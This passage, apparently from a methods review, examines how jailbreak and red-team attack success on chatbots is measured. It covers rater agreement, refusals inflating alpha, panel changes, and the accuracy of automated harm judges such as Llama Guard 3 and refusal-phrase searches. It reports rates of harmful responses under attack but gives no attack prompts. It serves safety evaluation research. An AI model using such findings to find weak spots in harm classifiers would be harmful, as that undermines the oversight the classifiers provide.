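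Stock refusals probably affect the alphas too. The raters gave 89% of Claude Sonnet 3.5's responses a score of 1, so any two of them should agree at least 79% of the time, but the published agreement is 64%. Ford and colleagues therefore seem to have counted stock refusals as a separate level when they calculated agreement. The three chatbots with the highest alphas also refused most often. Stock refusals made up 31% to 63% of their ratings and at most 13% of the other chatbots' ratings. Refusals are easy to recognize, so the high alphas may largely measure agreement about which responses were refusals.

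Comparisons between old and new chatbots depend on two different panels. Ford and colleagues report that attack success rose from 19% to 27% for the GPT models and from 9% to 19% for the Claude models. The rates for Pixtral and Qwen fell, whereas a second panel that was stricter about everything would have raised all the rates. The researchers also used a statistical model that allows for differences between raters. Its standard errors are about four times as large for comparisons between panels as for most comparisons within one, so changing panels made the comparisons less precise.

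The result for GPT depends on whether mild harm counts as a success. The share of ratings of 3 or higher fell from 15% for GPT-4o to 13% for GPT-5, while the share of 2s rose from 4% to 14%. GPT-5 almost never gave a stock refusal, so it may really have produced more mildly harmful answers, or the second panel may have been quicker to give a 2. Having the second panel rate some of GPT-4o's old responses would have helped settle this. For Claude, the share of ratings of 3 or higher rose from 6% to 8%.

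### Human labels as the reference for automated judges

Researchers check an automated judge by comparing it with human labels, so errors in those labels make a good judge look bad. Suppose a judge is always right, and a researcher tests it against our rater, who has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The test uses 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Rater: unsafe | Rater: safe |
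|---|---|---|
| **Perfect judge: unsafe** | 80 | 20 |
| **Perfect judge: safe** | 198 | 9,702 |

If the researcher treats the rater's labels as the truth, the perfect judge appears to catch only 80 of 278 harmful outputs, or 29%. Its kappa with the rater is 0.41. Another judge could score higher only by repeating some of the rater's mistakes, which it might learn to do if trained on that rater's labels.

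Two raters of this quality have a kappa of 0.22 with each other, and a perfect judge would agree with either of them more than that. This may explain why the raters in *Inter-Agent Influence* agreed with the automated scorer more often than with each other, and why the clinicians in DistressBench did the same with a panel of AI judges. For example, two raters who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes will agree on 68% of answers, while a perfect scorer will agree with each of them on 80%. But a scorer can also agree with people because it shares their misconceptions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need more careful labels to compare against, such as ones that several specialists have discussed.

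Wan and colleagues used one researcher's labels as their reference but do not treat those labels as the truth. The researcher found 48 harmful responses among 1,040, a success rate of 4.6%. The table compares five of the study's eight automated evaluators with that researcher.

| Evaluator | Harmful responses caught (of 48) | Safe responses flagged (of 992) | Success rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
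| GPT-4o, yes or no, with written criteria | 39 | 8 | 4.5% | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% | 0.79 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% | 0.69 |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 13 | 45 | 5.6% | 0.21 |

An evaluator can get the success rate nearly right even if most of its flags are wrong. OpenAI's tool came closer to the researcher's rate than Llama Guard 3 did, but only because its 45 false flags roughly offset the 35 harmful responses it missed. The evaluator with the highest kappa isn't necessarily the best choice either. GPT-4o missed nine harmful responses and Llama Guard 3 missed three, so a company that has people check every flag might prefer Llama Guard 3.

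Agreement among several AI judges can't replace human labels. Atil and colleagues had two researchers and three large language models rate the same 85 sets of responses that the students had rated. On a 0-to-1 measure of how similarly raters ranked the responses, the language models scored 0.68 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.44 to 0.57 with the researchers, compared with 0.66 between the students and the researchers.

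AI judges can also disagree widely. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models judge GPT-4o-mini's responses on six criteria, including safety, refusal and whether the response gave enough warnings. One set of 300 responses came from requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whom to hire. Another 56 came from requests involving violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. These are the results for the English responses:

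| Criterion | Advice and decisions: agreement | Advice and decisions: alpha | Violence and crime: agreement | Violence and crime: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Does it refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |

Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute high agreement with low alpha to one label being much more common than the other. That fits the refusal criterion, because almost none of the advice was a refusal, but it does not explain the difference in safety judgments. If the agreement figures are averages over pairs of judges, the rarer safety label made up about 15% of judgments on advice and 11% on violence and crime, so the labels were similarly skewed in both sets.

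A difference in standards is a better explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice unsafe, and its stated reason was that a language model should not give such advice. The other judges mostly accepted it. If five judges passed every response and the sixth flagged three quarters of them, agreement would be 75% and alpha −0.14, fairly close to the published result. Without human labels, the study cannot show whether Haiku was too strict or the other five were too lenient. Human raters could settle this only if their instructions said whether giving such advice is unsafe in itself.
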